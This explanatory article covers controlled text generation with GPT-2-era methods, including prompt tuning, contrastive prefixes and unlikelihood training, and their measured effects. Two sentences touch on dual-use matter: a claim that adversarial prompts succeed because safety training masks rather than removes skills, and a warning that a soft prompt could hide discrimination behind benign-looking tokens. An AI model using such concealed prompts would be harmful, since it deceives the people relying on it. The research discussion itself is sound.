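# Prompt tuning and unlikelihood training for steering language models away from undesired attributes

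## What does it mean to steer a language model's output?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It learns these probabilities from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, so it also learns the abuse they contain. Steering a model means shifting what it writes towards a wanted property, such as a positive tone, or away from an unwanted one, such as toxicity. Researchers usually call this controlled text generation.

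Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) showed the need for steering in *Plug and Play Language Models*. When they prompted GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, with only the name of an ethnic or religious group, between 8 and 12% of the continuations were toxic. Retraining on cleaner text is one remedy, but it is expensive for a large model and has to be repeated for each new property.

Two systems built around GPT-2 need less computation and leave the model itself unchanged. *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) puts a short sequence of trained vectors in front of the model's input, and *BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) adjusts the model's output scores as it generates text. Both teams reported strong control. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, tested these two systems and ten others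 on the same inputs with the same classifiers. In most cases, the results were worse than the original papers had reported. The reliability of this kind of steering remains in dispute.

### From scores to words

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is fixed and large, typically tens of thousands of tokens. Given a context, the model produces one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

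p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. A generation program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

A greedy program always picks the most probable token, which tends to produce repetitive text. A sampling program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the risk of sampling with a question about the capital of Australia. A good model gives Canberra the highest probability, but it also gives some to Sydney and Melbourne, so a random draw will sometimes pick one of them.

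Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the context is "The film was". Someone who dislikes the word "dull" lowers its logit from 2 to 0 and leaves the other three logits unchanged.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dull | 2 | 53.4% | 0 | 13.4% |
| great | 1 | 19.7% | 1 | 36.6% |
| long | 1 | 19.7% | 1 | 36.6% |
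| awful | 0 | 7.2% | 0 | 13.4% |

All four probabilities have moved, because all four share the same denominator. The three untouched tokens have each grown by the same factor, about 1.86, so their proportions to one another are what they were. That includes "awful", which is now nearly twice as likely as before. Pushing down one unwanted word hands its probability to everything else, wanted or not, so a method that aims at tone rather than at a single word has to move many logits at once and know which ones. (Adding the same number to every logit, on the other hand, changes nothing, since only the differences count.)

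### The target, and why nobody can hit it exactly

An attribute is the property being steered, such as positive sentiment, toxicity, or the presence of a given keyword. A discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a text has the attribute. A frozen model is a pretrained model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during steering.

With these three pieces one can write down what ideal steering would produce. Let p(x) be the probability that the frozen model gives to a text x, and p(a|x) the discriminator's estimate that x has attribute a. Dathathri and colleagues state the target as

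p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor keeps the text close to what the model would have written anyway, and the second favours texts with the attribute. If one text has probability 0.003 and a 10% chance of being positive, and another has probability 0.001 and a 90% chance, the products are 0.0003 and 0.0009. The second text began at a third of the first one's probability and ends at three times it.

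The formula also gives a method that *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes as simple but impractical. The method is to list every possible text, remove those that lack the attribute, and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are about 10^86 texts of twenty tokens, which is far too many to list.

A second exact method is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards every text that lacks the desired attribute. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that this is correct in principle but may be very inefficient in practice. The rarer the attribute, the more texts must be discarded. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, found that unsteered GPT-2 continued neutral openings positively 50% of the time, so rejection sampling would need two attempts on average. For openings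 they had selected for leading to negative text, the figure was 0.00%, so rejection sampling might never produce a positive continuation.

The formula can also be applied one token at a time, which is how the model generates text. By Bayes' rule, the steered probability of the next token is proportional to the model's own probability for that token, multiplied by the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if that token comes next. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) explains that this second probability is hard to compute because it is an average over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. A discriminator that sees only the beginning of the text has to guess at this average, since "The food was not" could begin a complaint or "The food was not just good but superb".

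Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing the probability that a model's output has a given whole-text property can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which most computer scientists think no efficient algorithm exists. Their proof uses an artificial model that writes m random bits, then stops if the bits satisfy a given logical formula in m variables and writes one more token if they do not. Each next-token probability is easy to compute. But the total probability of the texts that stop right after the m bits equals the number of solutions of the formula divided by 2^m, so anyone who could compute it could count the solutions, which is #P-hard. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that the computation is this hard for sentiment in GPT-2. Still, an ordinary neural classifier has no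 structure that would make the average over continuations easy to compute.

To get around this, Weng and colleagues replace the language model's possible continuations with those of a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, and restrict the classifier to a product of one weight per token. The average over continuations can then be computed exactly for the hidden Markov model, though not for the language model itself, and generation takes about 10% longer.

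Conditioning on a fixed opening, by contrast, takes no extra work, because, as Pachet and Roy note, one simply starts generating from it. This is part of the appeal of steering through the input. If someone can find an opening that has roughly the same effect as the condition "the text is positive", they can generate from that opening instead of having to enforce the harder condition directly.

### Where one can intervene

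Practical methods therefore approximate the target, and they differ in which part of the process they change. The most thorough option is to change the weights. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, from scratch on texts labelled with control codes such as "Reviews" or "Horror". A code at the start of the input then selects the style. Training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores of a Google machine-learning cluster, and the codes must be chosen before training.

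The second place to steer a model is the input. The weights stay frozen, and the steering comes from material placed before the user's text. This material can be an instruction in plain words or a control prompt, which is a short sequence of trained vectors that need not correspond to any words. DisCup uses a control prompt about ten vectors long. A discriminator helps train the prompt but is not used during generation.

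One can also leave both weights and input alone and alter the logits during generation, as in the four-token example. This is where BOLT works: it adds a vector of biases to the logits at each step and tunes these biases afresh for every text. BOLT uses neither prompt tuning nor unlikelihood training, the penalty on unwanted tokens that gives DisCup part of its name. The two systems have the same aim and the same kind of frozen model, and very little else in common. (Lorandi and Belz class both as "hybrid", but their scheme sorts systems by the techniques that go into them.)

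Three older methods that serve as baselines also act on the next-token scores or probabilities:

- FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, multiplies each candidate token's probability by a classifier's estimate that the finished text will have the attribute.
- GeDi, which Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, introduced, gets a similar estimate for all tokens at once by comparing a small model's predictions under the wanted label with its predictions under the opposite one.
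- DExperts, from Liu and colleagues, adds to the logits the difference between those of an "expert" model trained on desirable text and those of an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text.

PPLM, the method of Dathathri and colleagues, steers in a fourth place by changing the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate results used to compute the logits. At each step it shifts these activations slightly to raise a small classifier's score for the desired attribute.

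The remaining baselines revise a whole draft rather than generating text from left to right. They use an energy function, which gives a complete text a lower score the better it meets the constraints, and search for low-energy texts by making many small changes.

- COLD, by Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, represents the draft as a set of adjustable logits for each position and moves them downhill in energy with some random noise added.
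- MuCoLa, by Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, takes the same sort of noisy steps on the vectors that stand for the tokens, which are far smaller than a full set of logits.
- Mix and Match, by Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, blanks out one token at a time, has a gap-filling model propose a replacement, and accepts or rejects it according to the change in energy.

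All of these date from the years when researchers commonly studied GPT-2. *Semantic* control has since moved to larger models and other tools. For example, *SENSESHIFT* (2026) compares against prompting, instruction tuning and activation steering, with models of up to 120 billion parameters.

### Three measures that belong together

Control effectiveness is the share of generated texts that a classifier judges to have the requested attribute. Lorandi and Belz use three sentiment classifiers and average the three shares. When a model is asked to continue a neutral opening with either positive or negative sentiment, the baseline is around 50%, since a model that ignores the request will be right about half the time.

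Perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. A separate scoring model reads the T tokens of the text and computes

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as it would be with 20 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is usually taken as a sign of more fluent text, but Yang and Klein found a perplexity of 334 for Shakespeare's own lines and 44 for GPT-2's attempts to complete his couplets.

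Distinct-n measures diversity as the number of different sequences of n words or tokens divided by the total number of sequences. "Very very very good" has two different words out of four, so its distinct-1 is 0.5. Many papers take the measure from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), which addressed chatbots that answered everything with phrases like "I don't know". Distinct-n scores depend on how much text is counted together. The DExperts paper counts within the continuations of each prompt and reports a distinct-1 of 0.56 for positive steering, while Zhang and Song count across all the generated texts and report 0.18 for the same system.

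Control, fluency and diversity are each easy to achieve alone. If the goal is positive sentiment, a program that prints "wonderful" forever has perfect control, and one that prints the same pleasant sentence every time also has low perplexity, but neither produces varied text. Unsteered GPT-2 is fluent and varied, but its output isn't controlled. Dathathri and colleagues warn that a method that follows its classifier without constraint soon produces unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier, so they keep PPLM's output close to the original model's.

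Published comparisons include less extreme cases of the same thing. In Zhang and Song's tests, FUDGE turned 96.9% of neutral openings positive, the highest share of any method they tried, but its perplexity was 229, while most of the others stayed below 65. When Liu and colleagues tested BOLT's rivals on sentiment, they found the opposite pattern in COLD. Perplexity alone would rank COLD well above Mix and Match, at 9 against 67. But only 30% of COLD's three-word sequences were distinct, against 82% for Mix and Match, and an outside classifier found the requested sentiment in 55% of its texts, against 85%.

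## What can a tuned prompt change in a frozen model, and what does it pick up by accident?

The most familiar way to steer a model through its input is to write an instruction in words. Finding the best wording is hard because words can't be changed in small steps. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best prompt of reasonable length for a given model and task is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. Prompt tuning avoids this search by training vectors, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

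Varying a one-vector prompt can also produce more distinct completions than varying a one-token prompt. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single vector instead, they got 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively.

### Training ten vectors

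A language model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, the token's embedding. In GPT-2 large, the model that Zhang and Song steered, an embedding has 1,280 numbers. A control prompt of ten vectors is therefore a matrix P with 10 rows and 1,280 columns. Its rows go where the embeddings of ten opening tokens would go.

The standard recipe is that of Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021). Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, describe it as freezing the model's weights and optimising only the prompt that goes in with the text. With a positive film review as the training text, one step runs as follows:

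1. The program looks up the embeddings of the review's tokens x_1, …, x_T and puts the rows of P in front of them.
2. The frozen model processes the whole sequence and gives a probability for each token of the review, based on P and the tokens before it.
3. The program computes the loss L(P) = −Σ_t log p(x_t | P, x_1, …, x_{t−1}), which is small when the model gives the review a high probability.
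4. The program works out how a small change in each number in P would affect the loss, and moves each number a little in the direction that lowers it.

Researchers call this maximum-likelihood training, and pretraining uses the same loss. In step 4, the calculation starts at the logits. At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is that token's probability, minus 1 if it is the token that comes next in the review. The chain rule carries these derivatives back through every layer to P. The calculation uses the frozen weights, but the program never updates them.

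A tuned prompt of ten vectors, each with 1,280 numbers, has 12,800 trainable values. GPT-2 large has about 774 million weights, or about 60,000 for each trainable value. A developer can keep one prompt for positive sentiment and another for negative, and switch between them while using the same model.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced a related method that trains vectors at every layer of the network, while prompt tuning trains them only at the input. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, each prefix position takes two vectors per layer, or 49,152 numbers, compared with 1,024 for prompt tuning. The extra capacity matters, since performance dropped significantly when Li and Liang trained vectors at the input alone. Longer prefixes improved results up to about 10 positions for turning tables into text and 200 for summarising, then made them slightly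 worse. Zhang and Song use prompt tuning, with vectors only at the input.

### Film words in a sentence about doctors

As a baseline for their own method, Zhang and Song first trained control prompts by maximum likelihood alone, which amounts to plain prompt tuning. They trained one prompt on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, all from the sentiment-labelled dataset SST-5. They then used the prompts with GPT-2 large to continue openings taken from web pages on many subjects.

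The continuations often drifted to the topic of film. Given an opening about doctors who treat Medicaid patients, GPT-2 with the positive prompt continued with "a segment that's not well represented elsewhere in the film". To measure the drift, Zhang and Song hand-picked ten of the frequent words in SST-5: movie, movies, film, films, story, director, directors, comedy, audience and drama. At least one of these words appeared in 69.60% of the texts generated with the positive prompt and 56.56% of those generated with the negative one.

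Some of the ten, such as "story" and "audience", are ordinary words, so a few hits would turn up in any large set of texts. But the rates for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts on the same task were between 2.7% and 4.1%, and DisCup's was about 3%. Five human raters also noticed the drift. They scored how well each continuation fitted its opening from 0 to 10, and plain prompt tuning came last of four systems at 6.3, behind CTRL at 6.7 and DExperts at 6.9. That comparison used only 20 texts per system, so it is weaker evidence than the word counts.

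This happens because the loss adds up −log p over all the tokens of a review, weighting each equally. If a positive review contains the phrase "a charming film", raising the probability of either "charming" or "film" from 1% to 10% lowers the loss by log 10, or about 2.3, although "film" has nothing to do with sentiment. Film words also recur across reviews, whereas the wording of praise varies, so a general shift towards film talk lowers the loss on almost every example.

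The aim was to model p(x | positive), but the training texts were samples from p(x | positive film review). Every positive text in the collection was also about a film, so maximum likelihood training could not separate positive sentiment from film as a topic.

DExperts also trained its expert and anti-expert models on film reviews, yet its texts contained film words only about 3% of the time. This is probably because both models learned to give "film" a higher probability, so most of that increase cancels when DExperts subtracts one model's logits from the other's, while the difference between the models on words like "charming" and "dull" remains.

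### Learning from the opposite

Zhang and Song's second complaint about plain prompt tuning is that a prompt trained only on positive reviews gets no negative examples. It can learn what positive reviews contain, but not how they differ from negative ones.

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, had already addressed this for prefix-tuning. They train the prefixes for all the attributes together and add a second loss. For a text x with the label y, and with H_y as the prefix for that label, it is

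L_d = −log [ p(x | H_y) / Σ_y′ p(x | H_y′) ]

where the sum runs over all the prefixes. The fraction is the probability that one would assign to the correct label if one knew only how probable each prefix makes the text. Suppose the positive prefix makes a positive review three times as probable as the negative prefix does. The fraction is then 3/4 and the loss is 0.29. If the review becomes twice as probable under both prefixes, nothing changes. If it becomes twice as probable under the positive prefix alone, the fraction rises to 6/7 and the loss falls to 0.15. The total loss gives a weight of 0.8 to the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss and 0.2 to this contrastive one.

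Qian and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium with and without the contrastive loss. Without it, their method is the same as ordinary prefix-tuning.

| Task | No steering | Prefix-tuning | With contrastive loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive sentiment | 56.2% | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| Negative sentiment | 43.8% | 65.1% | 79.9% |
| News topic (4 topics) | 25.0% | 85.5% | 91.6% |
| DBPedia topic (14 topics) | 7.2% | 56.5% | 90.3% |
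| Toxicity (lower is better) | 57.4% | 51.7% | 21.7% |

The gains are largest for toxicity and for the 14 topics. Ordinary prefix-tuning hardly reduced toxicity. Qian and colleagues' explanation is that avoiding toxicity means *not* writing certain things, and examples of harmless text don't show what those things are. Perplexity barely changed for the sentiment texts but rose from 25 to 35 for the DBPedia texts.

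A plain English prompt did surprisingly well on sentiment. Putting "This is a positive review:" before the opening gave 74.4% positive texts, and the negative version gave 71.6% negative texts. Ordinary prefix-tuning did about as well in one direction and worse in the other. The sentiment test used only 15 openings, with 45 continuations each, so small differences are weak evidence.

Contrastive training doesn't remove the film words, however. If both prefixes make "film" more probable by the same factor, the contrastive loss doesn't change, but the ordinary loss, which carries four-fifths of the weight, still falls. Qian and colleagues also trained their sentiment prefixes on film reviews, and in one of their sample texts the opening "The book" continues with "I had read before I heard about the film". Removing the film words requires changing what the prompt learns to predict, as DisCup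 does.

### What a prefix does to attention

How much a better-trained prompt could achieve depends on what vectors at the front of the input can do inside the network. GPT-2 is a transformer, a kind of network that moves information between tokens through attention. At each position, an attention head scores the relevance of every token so far and turns the scores into weights with softmax. It then outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens.

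A prefix adds more candidates to this softmax. Petrov and colleagues worked out the consequence for a single layer. Let A_ij be the weight that position i gave to token j before there was a prefix, t_i the head's old output, and a_i the share of attention that a one-vector prefix now takes. Then

new weight on token j = (1 − a_i) · A_ij

new output = a_i · v + (1 − a_i) · t_i

where v is a fixed vector that depends only on the prefix. If a head used to split its attention 60, 30 and 10% over three words and the prefix takes half, the words now get 30, 15 and 5%. Their proportions are what they were, for the same reason that lowering the logit of "dull" left "great" and "awful" in proportion. The prefix can't make the head look at different words. It can only pull the output towards v.

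With ten prefix vectors, the pull can vary within a space of up to ten dimensions. In practice it hardly varies, because attention is spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way whatever the input, as Petrov and colleagues found.

They then trained very small transformers to see whether this matters. One, with a single layer and a single head, learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85%. Training a prefix instead gave 0%, because descending order requires the head to attend to the largest digits first, and it still attended to the smallest.

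A second model had learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so without a prefix the model did each about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix for any of the four tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90 and 98%. A deeper model trained on the same tasks could combine two of them, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But no prefix raised its accuracy above 1% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs.

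In a four-layer model, a prefix scored 0% on the counting task, while a method that makes small changes to the weights reached 92% with the same number of trainable values. The prefix's failure therefore can't be due only to a lack of trainable values.

These results may not fully apply to GPT-2. The proof about proportions covers only one layer. In a model with more layers, a shift in the first layer's output changes the second layer's input, so later attention patterns do change. Petrov and colleagues show that this indirect influence is still more limited than that of changing the weights, but they mostly studied toy problems and left large pretrained models to future work.

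The limit probably matters little for sentiment. GPT-2's training data contain plenty of praise and complaint, so a control prompt only has to select a kind of writing that the model can already produce. The same is true of film reviews, which would explain why as few as ten vectors can turn a sentence about doctors into a film review. Toxicity is more worrying, because if prompts select abilities without altering them, the model can still write abuse. Petrov and colleagues similarly take the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that safety training masks unwanted skills without removing them.

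Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat the pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with initial probabilities learned from its training data and updates them based on the input. A prompt is then evidence that can shift probability among the possibilities covered in training. But for some target tasks no prompt is optimal, and reaching the optimum requires changing the weights.

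### Proofs that a prompt can do anything

Several theorems seem to contradict this. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head, given a suitable prefix, can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any accuracy. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proved that one fixed transformer can compute every computable function, each with its own prompt.

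The theorems don't conflict given the weights they assume, which in both cases were chosen for the proof. In the 2024 construction, the prefix works as a table of sample points and their values, and the attention head looks up the points nearest to the input. This doesn't require a new attention pattern, so the earlier limit doesn't apply. Petrov and colleagues themselves say that real pretraining is unlikely to produce such weights.

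The prefixes can also be very long. For a sphere of dimension m, the length that guarantees an error of at most ε grows like ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²). At m = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, this is ε^−378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by more than 10^113. A better proof might lower this bound. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (2025) extends universality to a transformer with one layer and one head, but also proves that the prompt length needed to memorise data grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, put realistic numbers into that paper's construction and found that memorising two short input–output pairs would require a prompt length above 10^(10^640).

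Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that one attention layer with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when given the right soft prompt. The length of the prompt, the size of the numbers in it and the width of the network trade off against one another. This result weakens the objection that universality depends on hand-picked weights, although a random layer is still very different from a trained GPT-2.

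Limits that hold without special weights are more informative for steering. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes small datasets that a fixed single-layer transformer can't memorise with a prompt of any length. Meyer and colleagues prove that, for transformers of any depth and with any weights, the number of input–output pairs a prompt can reliably make the model memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. A prompt of ten vectors therefore could not hold a long list of answers, but a preference for cheerful continuations requires storing much less, and none of these theorems rules it out.

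### Why nobody can read the prompt

Zhang and Song found the film words by looking at the output, and probably would not have found them by inspecting the prompt. The obvious way to read a trained vector is to look up the token with the nearest embedding. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that this gives gibberish, and that feeding those tokens back to the model loses all the benefit of the original prompt.

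Khashabi and colleagues showed that even a readable result would prove nothing. They trained prompts for GPT-2 large on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. To the usual loss they added a penalty on the distance between the prompt and the embeddings of a text of their choice:

loss = task loss + γ · distance to the chosen text

The experiment used 62 texts: 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a large corpus. With γ at 0.01, the nearest tokens reproduced the chosen text almost word for word on four of the five tasks, and accuracy fell by about 2% or less on average. On the simplest sentiment task, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. One prompt's nearest tokens formed a line of computer code for keeping a number within a range, but the prompt sorted film reviews into five grades of sentiment about as well as an unrestricted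 prompt did.

Prompts that read as a correct description of their own task did no better than prompts that read as irrelevant text. The former lost about 1.6% of accuracy compared with unrestricted prompts, and the latter lost about 1.5%.

Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons why a prompt's nearest tokens may not describe what it does. First, each token is the nearest neighbour of a whole region of the vector space, so infinitely many prompts map to the same tokens. Second, small differences at the input can have large effects after many layers, so even a region that looks narrow contains prompts for many tasks. The disconnect was stronger in larger models, with the loss of accuracy shrinking from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. They warn that someone could supply a prompt for ranking job applicants that discriminates against a minority even though its nearest tokens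 describe a fair procedure.

Other ways of putting a prompt into words have since done better. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) has the model describe the prompt from its internal representation of it. The descriptions often named the right task. For prompts trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they also revealed biased features that the prompts had picked up from the training data, which is the same kind of accident as the film words. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a separate model to translate prompt vectors into ordinary language. When used as prompts, the translations kept only 32% of the original performance on average.

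## How does unlikelihood training make unwanted tokens less probable?

Unlikelihood training adds a second loss for tokens that the model should avoid, because maximum-likelihood training cannot mark a particular token as wrong. If such a token has probability p, this second loss is −log(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0, 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced this loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. Other researchers later applied it to contradictions and toxicity, where it's harder to tell which tokens cause the problem.

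### A remedy for repetition

Greedy generation often gets stuck in a loop. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on WikiText-103, about 100 million words from Wikipedia, and had it continue a sentence about the languages in a song. The continuation soon repeated only the word "Portuguese". On average, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

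Their token-level loss for position t is

L_t = −log p(x_t) − α · Σ_{c ∈ C_t} log(1 − p(c))

where every probability depends on the tokens before position t. The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss for the correct next token x_t. C_t is the set of unwanted tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Welleck and colleagues put into C_t every token that had already occurred in the passage, except the correct next one. This needs no human labels, and it spares repetitions that the human author actually wrote. Common words such as "the" are in C_t most of the time, so the loss also discourages the model from overusing them.

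This version trains the model only on human-written passages, but the loops occur in text the model generates. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level loss. The model continues a 50-token opening by 100 tokens, and the loss applies −log(1 − p) to every token in a repeated sequence. Half of the updates used this loss and half used the original one. The procedure took 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the initial training.

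The table gives the share of repeated four-word sequences for greedy generation and for beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial texts at each step.

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity on human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
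| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Welleck and colleagues report a 97% reduction in repeats, comparing greedy generation before unlikelihood training with beam search after it. With the same generation method before and after training, the reduction is 87% for greedy generation and slightly over 97% for beam search.

Crowdworkers preferred text from the model trained with both losses over text from the baseline in 82% of comparisons. The harder test was against the original model with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens and already cut repeats to about 1.5%. Crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model in 59% of those comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Language researchers preferred it in 83%, but they made only 36 judgements.

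The loss also reduced repeats in GPT-2 medium from 50.6% to 4.2%. Perplexity was 18.5 after this training, compared with 15.8 for a copy fine-tuned on the same data with likelihood alone, so the penalty made the model somewhat less accurate at predicting human text.

Unlikelihood training reduces repetition partly by making the model's top choices less probable in general, whether or not they are repeats. In a control experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in the model's own continuations, and greedy repetition fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so penalising any token in its output lowers a top choice and can break a loop. Penalising the repeated tokens instead worked better, reducing repetition to 13.0%.

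### From repeated words to contradictions

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the loss to chatbots in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They gave each unwanted token its own weight β(c), making the penalty −β(c) · log(1 − p(c)), and chose the tokens differently for each fault. For copying, they penalised tokens in sequences that the chatbot had repeated from the conversation so far. For overused words, β grew with the gap between how often the model used a word and how often people did.

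Unlikelihood training also reduced repetition in dialogue. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long answers, the share of repeated sequences within an answer fell from 61.7% to 5.5%. But penalising one fault could make another worse. On a dataset of conversations about Wikipedia articles, penalising only copying reduced it from 44.1% to 22.9% but raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%.

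Contradiction depends on meaning, so no simple rule can identify the tokens that cause it. Li and colleagues used a dataset of sentence pairs with labels such as "contradiction". The dataset's makers inferred these labels from crowdworkers' notes on what each sentence stated about its speaker. Li and colleagues applied the likelihood loss to consistent replies and the unlikelihood loss to every token of contradictory ones. Before this training, the model gave contradictions a lower perplexity (12.5) than neutral replies (36.7), probably because a contradiction repeats so many words of the sentence it contradicts. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9 and that of neutral replies to 39.4. Given a neutral reply and a contradiction, the model assigned the neutral one the higher probability 78% of the time, up from 18%.

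The penalty's effect depended on context as well as on the words themselves. The reply "I love running" had a perplexity of 226.9 after a speaker said they did not like running, but only 3.1 after the speaker said they did. Token penalties can therefore teach a model to distinguish meanings if the training data show the same words as both wanted and unwanted text.

In a more realistic test with full conversations, the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. All these figures measure the probability the model assigned to sentences the researchers supplied, not how often the chatbot contradicted itself in its own replies.

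### The push on each logit

The loss acts on the probabilities through the logits. Let u be the unwanted token, k any other token and z the logits. The derivative of −log(1 − p_u) with respect to p_u is 1/(1 − p_u). From the softmax formula, the derivative of p_u is p_u(1 − p_u) with respect to its own logit and −p_u·p_k with respect to the logit of k. Multiplying these and reversing the sign, because training moves downhill, gives the direction in which a training step pushes each logit:

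push on the unwanted token: −p_u

push on every other token k: +p_k · p_u / (1 − p_u)

Suppose that after "The film was" a model gives "awful" a probability of 60%, "terrible" 30% and "fine" 10%, and that "awful" is the unwanted token. The pushes, which add up to zero, are −0.6 on "awful", 0.3 × 0.6/0.4 = +0.45 on "terrible" and 0.1 × 0.6/0.4 = +0.15 on "fine".

A more obvious loss would be log p_u, the likelihood loss with its sign reversed. It pushes the unwanted token's logit by −(1 − p_u) and each other token's logit by +p_k, which gives −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1 in the example. For any probabilities, these pushes are in the same proportions as those from the unlikelihood loss, so the two losses differ only in strength. A third loss, p_u itself, which researchers have used in training models to reason, also differs only in strength. The table shows the push on the unwanted token under each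 loss.

| Loss | Token at 99% | Token at 60% | Token at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −log(1 − p_u), unlikelihood | −0.99 | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| log p_u | −0.01 | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| p_u | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.01 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes the unwanted token's probability, p_u, down less strongly as p_u approaches zero. If the model is trained to minimize log p_u instead, the push grows towards its maximum as p_u shrinks, and the loss has no lower bound. Halving p_u from 1% to 0.5% lowers log p_u by 0.69, as any halving does, but lowers the unlikelihood loss by only 0.005. A model trained on log p_u can therefore keep changing long after the unwanted token has become too unlikely to matter.

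The formulas only partly support unlikelihood training's reputation for instability. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives the same pushes and attributes the instability to the factor p_u/(1 − p_u), which grows without limit as p_u approaches 1. But p_k can never exceed 1 − p_u, so no single push is larger than p_u. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves that the sizes of all the pushes add up to 2p_u, which is 1.2 in the example and never exceeds 2.

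*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a similar claim about exploding gradients, but its better objection is that unlikelihood training pushes down hardest on the tokens the model is surest of. In flawed reasoning, many of these are commas, spaces and ordinary grammar, and penalising them damages the model's general command of language. The remedy is to penalise selectively. For example, *Pivot-SD* (2026) applies the penalty only at a few chosen tokens of a failed answer, because the rest often contains valid steps.

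Ordinary likelihood training already contains some of this penalty. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) splits the likelihood loss into a part that moves probability off disallowed tokens and a part that redistributes it among the allowed ones. If m is the total probability of the disallowed tokens, the split is

−log p(x_t) = −log(1 − m) − log[ p(x_t) / (1 − m) ]

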